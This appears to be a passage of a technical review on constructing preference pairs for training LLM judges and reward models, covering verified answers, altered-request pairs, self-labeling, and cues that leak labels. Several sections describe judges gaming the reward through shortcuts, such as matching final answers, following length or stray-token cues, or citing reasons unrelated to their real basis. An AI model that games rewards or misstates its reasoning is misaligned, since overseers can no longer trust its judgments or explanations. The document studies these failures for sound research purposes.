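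Known answers can also be used to train a judge without pairs. For *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct decide whether single answers to benchmark questions were correct and explain why. They checked each decision against the answer key and kept only the explanations that led to a correct decision as training text.

### How much checked pairs improve a judge

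Some of the most direct evidence on reasoning judges comes from Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*. They used GRPO to train a separate judge for each of three domains before combining them. The math judge had 25,000 pairs, of which 24,277 came from math problems with checkable answers and had passed a verifier. Its accuracy on the math parts of three benchmarks changed as follows:

| Benchmark (math part) | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After | R1-distilled Qwen 7B, before | After |
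|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 62.6% | 89.0% | 86.6% | 96.4% |
| RM-Bench | 60.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% | 90.3% |
| JudgeBench | 55.6% | 77.8% | 67.8% | 82.2% |

These gains are too large to be ordinary variation between runs, although JudgeBench has only 90 math pairs in this test. For the R1-distilled model, training on the math pairs also raised accuracy on RewardBench's code pairs from 86.8% to 91.6%, but lowered it on the safety pairs from 71.9% to 68.9%. Because the comparison is with an untrained judge, it doesn't show how much of the gain a judge would get from the same math problems with labels from a reward model.

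J1's results are harder to interpret because J1 always trains on its two kinds of pairs together. On PPE Correctness, the 70B judge's gains suggest a benefit from training on MATH pairs, but the 8B judge's gains don't fit that pattern. The 70B judge gained 12.9 points on the MATH portion and between 4.7 and 6.9 on each of the other four. The 8B judge gained more on general exam questions (9.3 points) than on MATH (7.1).

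The 7B judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* shows how much the starting model matters. It trained on none of the 180,000 checked pairs, yet it chose the correct solution in 88.0% of PPE's MATH pairs, slightly above the 86.0% of J1's 70B judge. Its starting model had already learned to solve math problems from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, and the judge also trained on Skywork-80K's math pairs, with labels from ArmoRM. Checked pairs are therefore not essential for judging mathematics at this level. The 32B judge, which did train on them, reached 94.3%, but its size could explain the difference.

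Zhu and colleagues have a cleaner comparison for scalar reward models. They further trained Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, on their code pairs. They then used the original and new versions to reward Qwen3-8B-Base as it learned to write code, with the same precautions against malformed output for both. The policy averaged 32.0% on four coding benchmarks when trained with the original version and 38.6% with the new one. Rewarding the policy directly with the unit tests gave 37.0%. Although the further training used only code, the new version scored higher on RM-Bench's math pairs (79.9%, up from 75.0%) and chat pairs (83.0%, up from 80.6%) as well as its code pairs (76.9%, up from 73.6%).

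### Sampled errors and planted errors

In all four sets, the errors are natural ones for the model that made them, because it was trying to answer correctly. But two independent attempts at a problem usually differ in many ways besides the error, such as method, length and layout, and the label doesn't indicate which difference matters.

Developers can also start from a good response and damage it. In Code-Preference-Pairs, a public dataset, the chosen response is a working program, and the rejected one is made by inserting bugs into it. The two programs are otherwise nearly identical, so the judge has to find the bug or guess. The pairs include only bugs that the person or model inserting them thought of. The label is also wrong if the change doesn't break the program. For example, replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" has no effect if the two values are never equal, and only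 a test that runs both versions can show whether they differ.

Math-Step-DPO-10K is a set of about 10,000 math pairs, each contrasting a correct step with a wrong one after the same opening. In the divisor problem, both responses would factor 360 correctly. One would then add one to each exponent before multiplying, while the other would multiply the exponents unchanged. The wrong steps come from models' own failed solutions, so the errors are natural, and the location of each error is known. Finding the first wrong step takes more work than comparing final answers, and whoever does it can make mistakes.

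Su and colleagues included 4,171 pairs from Code-Preference-Pairs among 24,201 code pairs, alongside human-labeled and other data. Because they trained on the whole mixture, their results don't show whether planted bugs are more or less useful than sampled ones. It is reasonable to use both, since sampled errors are mistakes that models actually make, and the judge has to look closely to find planted ones.

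### When the checker is wrong

A program that compares answers may reject a correct one because of its form or its position in the solution. If the stored answer is 1/2, a simple matcher may reject 0.5 or "one half", or miss the answer because it isn't in the expected place.

A small error rate can do a lot of damage on easy problems. Suppose a matcher wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. If a model solves a problem half the time, 100 attempts yield 50 wrong answers and 1 correct answer that the matcher rejects, so about 2% of the supposedly incorrect responses are in fact correct. If the model solves the problem 95% of the time, there are 5 wrong answers and 1.9 falsely rejected ones, and the share rises to 28%. At 99%, it is 66%. (In practice the errors cluster, because a model that always writes 0.5 fails the match every time and produces no pair at all.)

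Tests that accept faulty programs cause the opposite problem on hard tasks. If the model solves a task 5% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass the tests, 28% of the programs that pass are wrong.

Wrongly rejecting a correct answer or accepting a faulty program rarely reverses a label. The rejected answer is usually paired with another correct one, and the accepted program with another faulty one, so the responses don't differ in correctness as their label implies. The judge may still learn a pattern from these pairs, such as a preference for answers in a form that the matcher can read.

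A mistake in the stored answer is worse. If the key for the divisor problem said 23 because whoever wrote it forgot to count 1 as a divisor, every solution with the same oversight would be labeled chosen and every correct solution rejected. For code, DeepCoder guards against this by keeping only problems that have at least five tests and an official solution that passes all of them.

Large synthetic collections have no official solutions to check against. KodCode used GPT-4o to write both the candidate solutions and the tests, and kept combinations that agreed. It also required the tests to exercise every branch of the solution's code. But if GPT-4o misread the problem, its solution and its tests may share the misreading, and running every branch doesn't help if the solution lacks a branch it needs. rStarCoder instead used QwQ-32B to write 16 solutions per problem and looked for a majority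 that gave identical outputs on at least 50 inputs, though the majority can also be wrong.

Zhu and colleagues measured the cost by training a second scalar reward model on attempts at KodCode problems. They used each reward model to train the same policy on the same new problems:

| Source of the reward model's pairs | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|
| KodCode (model-written tests) | 23.8% | 28.2% | 11.6% |
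| DeepCoder (verified tests) | 24.5% | 30.8% | 16.0% |

The difference on CodeForces is large, but the one on LiveCodeBench could be noise. The problems changed along with the tests, so weaker tests may not fully explain the differences. Results differed in the same direction when policies were trained directly on the tests, with no reward model. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 37.0% on four benchmarks after training on DeepCoder, 35.4% after rStarCoder and 33.5% after KodCode.

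A related choice is whether to count a program as correct if it passes most of the tests. For AceCodeRM, an earlier scalar reward model for code, accepted programs had to pass more than 80% of the tests, and there had to be a minimum gap between the two programs in a pair. Zhu and colleagues tried a threshold of 70% and concluded that it added noise to the labels, since the policy's average score was 37.9%, compared with 38.6% when programs had to pass every test. But the looser rule did better on CodeContests (35.0% against 33.9%) and CodeForces (21.4% against 19.6%), and almost all of the deficit came from MBPP, a set of simpler programming tasks (71.1% against 75.9%). Requiring every test to pass is easier to justify in principle, but this experiment found little overall difference between the two rules.

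Even a perfect matcher checks only the final answer. Asked how many divisors 360 has, a model could divide 360 by 15, the product of its odd prime factors 3 and 5, and get the correct answer, 24, by a method that has nothing to do with counting divisors. This solution could be paired with one that used the right method but slipped in the final multiplication. The lucky solution would then be labeled the better one, and a judge that preferred the sound method would lose its reward. Lucky answers are much more common on questions with few possible answers. A model that guesses blindly on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time.

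Rules that check instruction-following are similarly limited. A function can confirm that a summary has fewer than 20 words, but not that it summarizes the text. If a useless 12-word response is paired with a good 21-word one, the rule labels the useless one as better. The pair then teaches the judge to put the constraint above everything else, which the developer may not have intended.

### Judges that solve the problem themselves

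A judge can earn full reward on sampled math pairs without reading either solution properly. It solves the problem, looks at the two final answers, and picks the one that matches its own. If it solves a share $s$ of the problems and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{1+s}{2},$$

so a judge that solves 80% of the problems gets 90% of the verdicts right. (The figure is a little lower if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the responses.) Since the reward depends only on the verdict, nothing in training discourages this strategy.

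Whitehouse and colleagues observed part of this behavior in J1. The trained judge often wrote its own reference answer and compared the responses with it. It also set out criteria and rechecked the responses for correctness, so it wasn't only matching final answers. Their analysis doesn't establish which of these steps determined the verdict.

Results in *Reward Reasoning Model* are consistent with this. Its developers trained a second judge, DirectJudge, on the same pairs to give a verdict with no written reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge scored 98.3% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs and DirectJudge 90.9%, while DirectJudge was slightly ahead on ordinary chat pairs. Written reasoning helps most when there is a problem to work out. The 7B reasoning judge was right on 88.0% of PPE's MATH pairs but only 57.9% of its pairs on graduate-level science. We would expect this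 gap if the judge's verdicts depended on solving the problem, but graduate-level science is also harder to read carefully, so these scores can't separate the two explanations.

A more telling test would pair a sound solution with one that contains a serious error but whose last line has been changed to the correct answer. A judge that reads the steps should still prefer the sound solution, while one that only compares answers should do no better than chance.

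Solving the problem and comparing final answers is a shortcut that works well when the judge is choosing among candidate answers to problems it can solve. It fails on proofs, on two solutions with the same answer, and on problems beyond the judge's ability, where following someone else's argument may be easier than finding one. Pairs like those in Math-Step-DPO-10K can discourage the shortcut if the judge sees only the shared opening and the two next steps, because it has no final answers to compare. TIR-Judge's code tool helps the judge check calculations in a response, but also makes it easier to take the shortcut by computing the answer independently.

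### Which model should write the responses

None of these groups compared judges trained on the same problems with responses from different models, so the choice rests mostly on indirect evidence.

The policy that the judge will later score is a natural source of responses, since the pairs then contain the mistakes that the judge will encounter. Zhu and colleagues used a policy's training attempts because its programs range from poor to good as it improves, which gives variety without a collection of different models. The attempts are also already available if the policy is being trained anyway. However, a strong policy makes few mistakes, so most problems yield no pair. The problems that do yield pairs are also the ones where falsely rejected answers make up the largest share of the "incorrect" responses.

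Weaker models supply errors with less compute, which may be why the developers of the Reward Reasoning Model used models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. But if the models differ in strength, a judge could do well by recognizing the stronger model's style. Suppose a developer samples four solutions each from a small model that is right 40% of the time and a larger one that is right 80% of the time. If every correct solution can be paired with every incorrect one, the pairs that mix the two models will favor the larger one. On average, its solution is the correct one in 7.7 of these pairs per problem, and the smaller model's is correct in 1.3. Pairing solutions only within the same model avoids this and still lets the developer use several models.

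The evidence suggests that the model writing the responses doesn't have to be the same as the eventual policy. Zhu and colleagues' pairs all came from Qwen3-8B-Base, but compared with rewarding the policy directly through unit tests, the resulting reward model added 4.2 points for the larger Qwen3-14B-Base and 1.6 for the 8B policy. Both policies belong to the same family, so this is a modest test of transfer. J1 is a test of more distant transfer. Its MATH solutions came from Mixtral, yet training raised the 70B judge's accuracy on JudgeBench pairs written by GPT-4o from 48.6% to 60.0%, though most of its training pairs were not checked against known answers.

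On present evidence, a sensible default is to sample responses from the intended policy, add responses from weaker models for problems the policy nearly always solves, and pair only responses from the same model. Rejected responses to easy problems are worth checking again, with a better matcher or by a person, because a matcher's mistakes are concentrated among them.

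## Pairs for open-ended prompts that no program can check

A program can't check the response to "Write an email asking my landlord to fix the heating, which has been off for three days." To avoid paying for human labels, developers build pairs in which one response should be worse, or have a model choose the better of two ordinary responses. That model can even be the judge being trained.

### Answering a different request

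The obvious way to get a bad response is to ask a model for one. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, used a less direct method. For the heating email, it works as follows:

1. A model answers the request as usual. Its email asks the landlord to repair the heating, and it becomes the chosen response.
2. The model reads the request and its own answer, then writes a related request with a different meaning, such as "Write an email asking my landlord for permission to install a heater."
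3. It writes a good answer to the new request, and this becomes the rejected response.
4. The developer discards the altered request and stores the original one with the two emails in random order.

Both emails are polite, well organized and about heating. The rejected one is worse only because it doesn't ask for the repair the user wanted, so the judge has to compare each email with the user's request.

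When Wang and colleagues asked for a bad response directly, the resulting judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench, compared with 83.8% when the bad response came from an altered request. This is weak evidence for altering the request, because scores with altered requests ranged from 80.0% to 83.9% depending on which models wrote the responses and the example judgments.

### From Self-Taught Evaluators to J1

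For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues took prompts from WildChat and had Mixtral 8x22B write both responses. For each pair, a model wrote 15 judgments, and they kept one whose verdict matched the label. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on the kept judgments, without reinforcement learning, and used the new judge to write the next set. After five rounds of this, accuracy on RewardBench had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%.

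Saha and colleagues reused these pairs, together with their MATH pairs, to train EvalPlanner, a judge that writes an evaluation plan and then follows it. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes judgments with the right verdict more likely relative to judgments of the same pair with the wrong verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues reused the same data for J1, so its 17,000 WildChat pairs and the selection of their prompts date from 2024.

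That selection makes the pairs less open-ended than they sound. Mixtral sorted the WildChat prompts into categories such as creative writing, asking for advice and reasoning, and Wang and colleagues kept 20,582 from the reasoning category because they expected these to be challenging. Compared with WildChat as a whole, the selected prompts are more about logic and science and less about relationships and entertainment. One of them asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000", which a program could check. Whitehouse and colleagues describe the WildChat prompts as typically subjective, but J1 was probably trained on few requests for poems or letters.

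### Giving the bad response to the stronger model

If the same model writes both responses, they are about equally polished. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) went further and had the stronger of two models write the bad response. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the good response to the original prompt. It also rewrote the prompt to be slightly off-topic, and the newer DeepSeek-V3-0324 answered that version for the bad response. The researchers reasoned that the reward model could otherwise tell the two responses apart too easily.

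A judge that favors the stronger model's style gets these pairs wrong. If every pair followed this pattern, though, the judge could learn to prefer the weaker model's style instead. The NVIDIA group mixed the new pairs with human-labeled ones from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. About 36,000 of the 82,000 pairs in the mixture appear to be new, judging by the sizes of the other two sets.

Wang and colleagues also asked strong models for subtly wrong answers to the original prompts, but they report only that this was unsuccessful. One likely difficulty is that the error has to be subtle enough to escape a quick reading but serious enough to make the response worse. Altering the request avoids having to ask the model for a bad answer.

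A scalar reward model with 72 billion parameters, trained on the mixture, scored 95.2% on RewardBench. This result doesn't separate the effect of the constructed pairs from that of the human-labeled ones, and it may not carry over to judges that write out their reasoning.

### Whether the altered response is really worse

The label is right only if the answer to the altered request helps the user less than the answer to the original. Suppose the model alters the heating request to "Write a polite email asking my landlord to repair the radiators." A good answer to this is also a good answer to the original. If the user's request was vague, the altered version may be more specific and its answer more useful.

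The method also assumes, without checking, that the chosen response is good. Mixtral may well have answered some of the harder reasoning prompts wrongly. The label then ranks a wrong answer to the user's question above a right answer to another question. That ranking is defensible, but it doesn't teach the judge to notice the error.

The percentage question, which Wang and colleagues print as an example of their training data, shows how the assumption can fail. Both responses use the same formula and reach 35%. Response A gives the result as a "percentage difference", and Response B gives it as a "percentage increase from 12000 to 16200". The training judgment describes both as correct and clear, but A wins on the grounds that B is less precise in calling a line of its working "percentage calculation". B could just as well have won, since it states the direction of the change, so a judge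 trained on this text learns to invent a reason for an arbitrary label.

The filter in Self-Taught Evaluators removes few such pairs. It drops a pair only if none of the 15 sampled judgments matches the label. If each judgment matches with probability $p$, the pair survives with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{15}.$$

When the two responses are equally good and the model picks at random, the pair is kept more than 99.99% of the time. Even if the label is wrong and the model agrees with it only 10% of the time, the pair is kept 79% of the time. When that happens, the judgment added to the training data supports the wrong response.

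Wang and colleagues don't report how often the labels are wrong. The Nemotron-Cascade group checked its rewritten prompts by hand and with a language-model judge and found their quality high, but a good rewrite doesn't guarantee a worse response. Indirect evidence suggests that most labels in Self-Taught Evaluators are right. Over five rounds of training on them, the judge's agreement with human labels on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, which would be unlikely if a large share of the labels were reversed. Several people could estimate the error rate directly by comparing a few hundred of the pairs without seeing the labels, which would take much less work than labeling a whole dataset.

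### Relevance, accuracy and tone

In a typical altered-request pair, the responses differ in whether they do what the user asked, so a judge should learn relevance from these pairs better than any other quality. The results mostly support this. Over five rounds, Wang and colleagues' judge improved from 58.9% to 84.2% on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, its largest gain in any category. However, many of those questions come from LLMBar, an older test that also used answers to a similar but different instruction as rejected responses, so the judge was partly trained on the kind of pair it was tested on.

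The choice of prompts also matters. After one round of training on altered-request pairs made from WildChat's reasoning prompts, the judge had 70.6% accuracy on the difficult chat questions. After one round on pairs made the same way from WildChat's coding prompts, it had 55.9%, slightly below the untrained judge.

The pairs may also make a judge less likely to favor a response for its style, since the rejected response is as polished as the chosen one. Saha and colleagues tested the Self-Taught Evaluator on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, which measure this bias. It scored 72.4%, compared with 63.3% for Llama 3.1 70B without judge training.

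Accuracy is a different matter. An email asking permission to install a heater can be entirely accurate, and a judge can pick the right response without checking a single fact. On JudgeBench, where one response is correct and the other isn't, Saha and colleagues found that the Self-Taught Evaluator scored 48.3% and Llama 3.1 70B 50.3%. They also trained two versions of EvalPlanner, each on 2,500 prompts from one source:

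| Training data | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 70B) | 70.2% | 82.8% | 86.0% |
| WildChat, altered requests | 82.9% | 91.7% | 89.3% |
| MATH, checked answers | 79.8% | 90.1% | 93.4% |

The checked pairs improved reasoning more than the altered requests did, but improved difficult chat slightly less. But training on MATH alone produced most of the improvement in difficult chat. It also raised the safety score by 7.3 points, although competition problems contain no requests to refuse. Some of the gain on these benchmarks evidently comes from practice at judging, whatever the subject. A higher safety score after training on altered requests is therefore poor evidence that the pairs contained useful safety examples.

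The two answers differ in tone or taste only if the altered request happens to change them. A developer could arrange this by having the model rewrite the heating request as "Write a furious email...", which would produce two emails about the same repair in different tones. Self-Taught Evaluators prompts the model only for a related request with a different meaning. On MT-Bench, a set of questions with human comparisons of the answers, its judge's agreement with people rose after training on coding (from 73.8% to 81.8%) but fell on writing (70.0% to 68.5%) and role-play (78.8% to 75.2%). The two declines may be noise, and a set of creative prompts might have given a different result.

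The 70B version of J1 fits the same pattern. Whitehouse and colleagues report that it gained 17.1 points over its starting model on the 205-pair instruction-following test, but only 0.4 points on the human votes in PPE Preference. EvalPlanner, trained on the same pairs with DPO, lost 0.3 points on PPE Preference. However, the 8B version of J1 gained 3.9 points there, so the pairs may help a weak judge learn preferences that a stronger one already has.

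### Constructed labels compared with human labels

The closest comparison is again in Self-Taught Evaluators. Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 70B in the same way on HelpSteer2, with labels computed from the annotators' ratings. The introduction compares 88.7% on RewardBench for constructed pairs with 85.6% for HelpSteer2. But the first figure comes from a judge with several rounds of training and a vote over 32 judgments per pair, and the second from one round without voting. Matching the rounds gives a different picture:

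| Round | Overall: constructed | Overall: HelpSteer2 | Difficult chat: constructed | Difficult chat: HelpSteer2 | Reasoning: constructed | Reasoning: HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.9% | 85.6% | 69.0% | 70.0% | 82.6% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 86.3% | 75.4% | 72.4% | 81.7% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 79.1% | 74.2% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 87.0% | 80.3% | 77.2% | 82.2% | 85.1% |

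Neither source is clearly better overall. HelpSteer2 was ahead on reasoning in every round, even though the constructed pairs used prompts chosen for reasoning. This is probably because the formula that turns HelpSteer2's ratings into labels gives correctness the most weight, while the altered-request method never checks correctness. The constructed pairs were ahead on difficult chat from the second round on.

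Mixing the two sources didn't clearly help. Training on constructed and human-labeled examples in ratios of 5:1, 2:1 and 1:2 gave RewardBench scores of 85.8%, 83.3% and 85.8%. The scores don't rise or fall steadily with the ratio, so the differences probably reflect variation between runs.

J1 is often cited as evidence that constructed pairs can replace human labels. It does well against judges trained on much larger sets of existing preference data, though they also differ in size, starting model and training method. Whitehouse and colleagues give these results on the two halves of PPE:

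| Model | Training pairs | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (J1's starting model) | None | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| J1 70B | 22,000 constructed or checked | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | 237,000 | 64.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-BTRM 27B (scalar) | 237,000 | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | Not trained as a judge here | 67.1% | 57.6% |

J1 clearly leads on correctness, where its MATH pairs could have helped, but a scalar reward model less than half its size does better on human preferences. J1's 93.3% on RewardBench is somewhat inflated because Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which version of the judge to keep. These results support constructed pairs as a cheap way to train a good general judge, but they are much weaker evidence that such pairs teach a judge what people like.

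### Labels from another model

Two ordinary answers to the heating request might differ in tone, length and detail, with neither written to be worse. A labeling model can choose between them based on any of these differences, so its labels can cover qualities that altered requests leave out. GPT-4o labeled 80,000 of the Reward Reasoning Model's 420,000 training pairs.

The PPE results give a rough idea of how reliable GPT-4o's labels are. GPT-4o agreed with 67.1% of the human votes, slightly more than J1. But it picked the correct response in only 57.6% of the correctness pairs, where random guessing would be right half the time. It is a reasonable labeler for the heating email but a poor one for a hard exam question, which is a good reason to use an answer key or tests wherever they exist.

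### Labels from the judge's own verdicts

A judge in training can also supply its own labels. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) hid the human labels in HelpSteer3 and rewarded the judge for agreeing with a label computed from its own verdicts. The simplest such label would be the majority verdict of the current rollouts. If the judge picks the better response in a pair 70% of the time, the majority of 8 rollouts is right 81% of the time, tied 14% and wrong 6%, so rewarding agreement with the majority usually improves the judge. But if the judge is right only 30% of the time on a pair, the majority is wrong 81% of the time, and training usually reinforces the mistake.

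ConsistRM's main safeguard is a memory of earlier labels. Count a verdict for Response 1 as −1 and one for Response 2 as +1. The label is the sign of

$$\text{average of the 8 current verdicts} + \text{average of the pair's past labels}.$$

Suppose every past label favored Response 2, but 5 of the 8 current rollouts choose Response 1. The current average is (3 − 5)/8 = −0.25 and the past average is +1, so the sum is +0.75 and the label remains Response 2. The three rollouts that chose Response 2 get a reward of +1 and the other five get −1. If the sum is zero, no rollout gets a reward. A rollout that matches the label also gets a bonus of 0.1 if its written critique is among the most similar to the others in its group.

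The memory prevents sudden swings, but it also makes early mistakes hard to correct. In the example, even eight verdicts for Response 1 would only bring the sum to zero. A label can reverse only after a pass through the data in which every rollout's verdict went against it, and training makes only four passes. Liang and colleagues report that the labels' accuracy, measured against the hidden human labels, rose from 80.3% to 91.5% over the first 320 training steps. Some of that rise may come from doubtful pairs losing their labels when the sum is zero.

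For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, average scores on five benchmarks were:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| GRPO with human labels | 72.5% |
| GRPO with majority labels | 71.7% |
| ConsistRM without the critique bonus | 72.2% |
| ConsistRM | 73.5% |
| ConsistRM without the memory | 70.4% |

Removing the memory canceled the whole gain. ConsistRM beat training on human labels for all four starting models that Liang and colleagues tried, by an average of 1.3 points (1.5 in the abstract). But the human-label version didn't include the critique bonus, which would work equally well with human labels. Without the bonus, the results were almost the same, 72.2% with the judge's own labels and 72.5% with human labels.

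Human labels helped select the training pairs, so the paper's description of this as training without human annotations isn't quite accurate. Liang and colleagues first removed every pair on which all 8 rollouts matched the human label. A developer without labels couldn't do this, because they couldn't tell whether a unanimous verdict was right. HelpSteer3 had also excluded pairs on which annotators disagreed widely. Raw pairs of responses would include more close calls, and the judge's initial verdicts on them would probably be less accurate.

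GRAM-R2, a reasoning reward model from 2025, is also self-trained on unlabeled pairs and learns to write a rationale for each preference. Self-training makes a judge more consistent, and usually more accurate where it was already right more than half the time. It can't correct a bias that all the rollouts share. If the judge always prefers the longer email, every rollout will give the same verdict and the computed label will match it. Correcting that bias requires labels from another source, and a few hundred human comparisons would at least reveal it.

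## Cues that reveal the label without judgment

A judge can learn to favor longer emails even from correct labels if the better email in most training pairs is also the longer one. Length then reveals the label, because the judge can use it to predict the label without assessing quality. A stray token that appears only in rejected responses also reveals the label.

### Why the reward can't detect a shortcut

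Suppose a judge samples 8 rollouts on a pair in which a cue points to the right response. Four rollouts follow the cue and reach the right verdict. The other four compare the responses properly, and three of them are right. With 7 of 8 correct, each right verdict gets an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65, as in the Schrödinger example. The rollouts that followed the cue therefore average +0.38, while those that compared the responses average −0.38, so training makes following the cue more common. Once every rollout follows the cue, all of them are correct, their advantages are zero, and the pair provides no further training signal.

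A judge can rely on a cue without mentioning it in its written reasoning. For example, it can pick the longer response and then explain that the response is more thorough. The RM-R1 paper (Chen et al.) includes a judgment of two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, written by a judge trained only by reinforcement learning, without first imitating a stronger model's judgments. The judge's criteria were relevance (40%), comprehensiveness (30%) and clarity (30%), with no weight given to medical accuracy.

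RIGHTDIFF measures how often a judge reaches the right verdict without citing the evidence in a reference list. Training the judge with a reward for the verdict alone raised that rate from 11.5% to 21.6%. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, which has the same lead author, reports that training on verdicts raised a judge's overall accuracy on HelpSteer3 pairs from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered its accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%.

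These results show that the judges' stated reasons got worse, but not necessarily that the judges turned to surface cues. Language models helped write the reference evidence, so the list may omit sound reasons, and giving one of those counts against the judge. Results on RM-Bench, which penalizes reliance on style, are also inconclusive. After training on verdicts alone, the 8-billion-parameter RIGHTDIFF judge fell from 73.5% to 71.8%, while the 4-billion-parameter judge in the other paper rose from 72.1% to 73.2%.

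### The turn marker in Skywork-80K

When Chen and colleagues prepared Skywork-80K for RM-R1, they found that the rejected responses in its Magpie Ultra part consistently contained a token that opens a new chat turn, and the chosen responses did not. The rejected responses also tended to run over several turns, while the chosen ones were usually a single answer. This part makes up about 30% of the set and consists mainly of math and code. A judge could earn full reward on these pairs by looking for that one token, without solving any of the problems.

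The paper doesn't explain how the marker got there. Perhaps the model that wrote the responses sometimes failed to stop after its answer, then wrote the user's next message and replied to that too. ArmoRM, the reward model that supplied the labels, probably gave such text the low scores it deserved. The labels may therefore be correct, in which case checking them would not expose the problem.

Chen and colleagues removed the whole part. That left 54,146 pairs from Skywork-80K, to which they added 8,000 code pairs and 10,000 math pairs from other sources. Deleting only the marker would have left the extra turns as a cue. Cutting each rejected response at the marker would have removed both, but ArmoRM had scored the full text, and the shortened response might be as good as the chosen one. Anyone who wants to keep these pairs would have to cut the rejected responses and relabel the pairs.

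Neither the RIGHTDIFF paper nor *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, which both used the set later, mentions removing the Magpie Ultra part, although both describe removing error comments from their code pairs. Their filters may have reduced the problem by accident. For reinforcement learning, both groups kept only pairs that the judge got right in 2 to 6 of 8 rollouts, which would exclude pairs where the judge already followed the marker and got all 8 right. But they didn't apply this filter to the pairs they used for the earlier fine-tuning on written judgments. Screening the labels with a larger model probably didn't help either, because the labels were correct and the larger model would be likely to agree with them.

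RM-R1 removed the flawed part before training, so its results don't show how much harm that part does. The main harm is probably wasted training. Ordinary responses don't contain the marker, so a judge that relies on it has learned nothing useful and has had less practice with math and code. Length and formatting are more dangerous because every response has them. A judge that relies on them will do so whenever it is used, and a policy trained on its verdicts will learn to write in the style that the judge scores highly.

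### Length and formatting

The RM-Bench results that Chen and colleagues list include four versions of a 13-billion-parameter Tülu model, each trained with DPO on a different preference dataset:

| Preference data | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 86.7% | 64.3% | 25.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 82.8% | 60.2% | 29.5% |
| Stack Exchange | 79.5% | 63.0% | 37.2% |
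| HH-RLHF | 53.6% | 63.0% | 69.6% |

When the answers have the same style, the four models are about equally accurate. When the styles differ, the Nectar model picks the more elaborate answer about 81% of the time and the HH-RLHF model about 42%. The preference data therefore seems to affect both how strongly a model responds to style and which style it favors. These are chat models whose word probabilities serve as scores, so the size of the effect may differ in judges that reason in writing.

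Judges trained by reinforcement learning are also affected, though less so. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge that started from Qwen scored 79.2% when the correct answer was more elaborate and 59.7% when the wrong one was. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model scored 89.0% and 46.6%. The two models differ in starting point and training data as well as in whether they reason.

One countermeasure is to add pairs in which the usual cue points to the wrong response. OffsetBias, one of the sources of Skywork-80K, does this with rejected responses that look good but contain errors. The number of such pairs matters. Suppose the longer response wins in a share $q$ of the ordinary pairs and loses in every added pair. Length stops predicting the label when the added pairs make up a share

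$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{2q}$$

of the whole set. If the longer response wins 60% of the ordinary pairs, the added pairs must be 17% of the set, and at 70% they must be 29%. OffsetBias is 10.4% of Skywork-80K, which would balance the set only if the longer response won no more than 56% of the other pairs.

The RM-Bench results suggest that these pairs don't fully remove the bias toward length. Skywork's scalar model, which was trained on them, scored below chance when the wrong answer was more elaborate, and a reward model from the OffsetBias project scored 50.2%. We can't tell how much the pairs helped without versions of the same models that weren't trained on them. A judge might also learn to recognize the added pairs by their topic or wording and keep favoring length everywhere else. It is safer to balance length within each source, so that the longer response wins about half the time in the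 math pairs, the chat pairs and so on.

To keep formatting from revealing the label, a builder can remove Markdown from both responses or have a model rewrite both in the same style. Rewriting can introduce errors, so pairs that were already checked need to be checked again. Length should still have some influence on the judgment, because users sometimes need the longer answer.

Another option is to change the training objective and leave the pairs alone. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, did this for scalar reward models. They reasoned that a response that addresses the prompt carries information about the prompt, while padding and flattery carry little. They trained a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone, and used its error, $s$, as a measure of how far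 the response strays from the request. With $r$ as the reward model's score, the loss for each pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big((r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) + k\,(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})\big),$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the correction. If the chosen response strays further than the rejected one, the added term is positive and the reward model learns less from the pair. If the rejected response strays further, the model learns more. The correction causes trouble with safety data because a refusal looks off-topic, so Lu and colleagues switch it off when the chosen response strays much further than the rejected one.

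The decoder preferred an original response to a restyled rewrite 87.7% of the time, and a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. But the decoder was only close to 50% accurate at telling chosen responses from rejected ones. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the decoder adds information the labels lack. The low accuracy also makes the RewardBench improvement harder to explain, since a correction almost unrelated to human preferences wouldn't obviously help a model predict them.

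### Traces of how the pair was made

The writing style of the model that produced a response is a cue in open-ended pairs as well as in checked ones. When the two responses in a pair can't come from the same model, each model should write the chosen response about as often as the rejected one within each kind of prompt.

Refusals can reveal the label in a similar way. If most prompts in a set like the WildGuard pairs are harmful, a judge can predict the label from "I can't help with that" without reading the prompt. Adding enough harmless prompts, especially ones that sound dangerous, removes the advantage of this shortcut.

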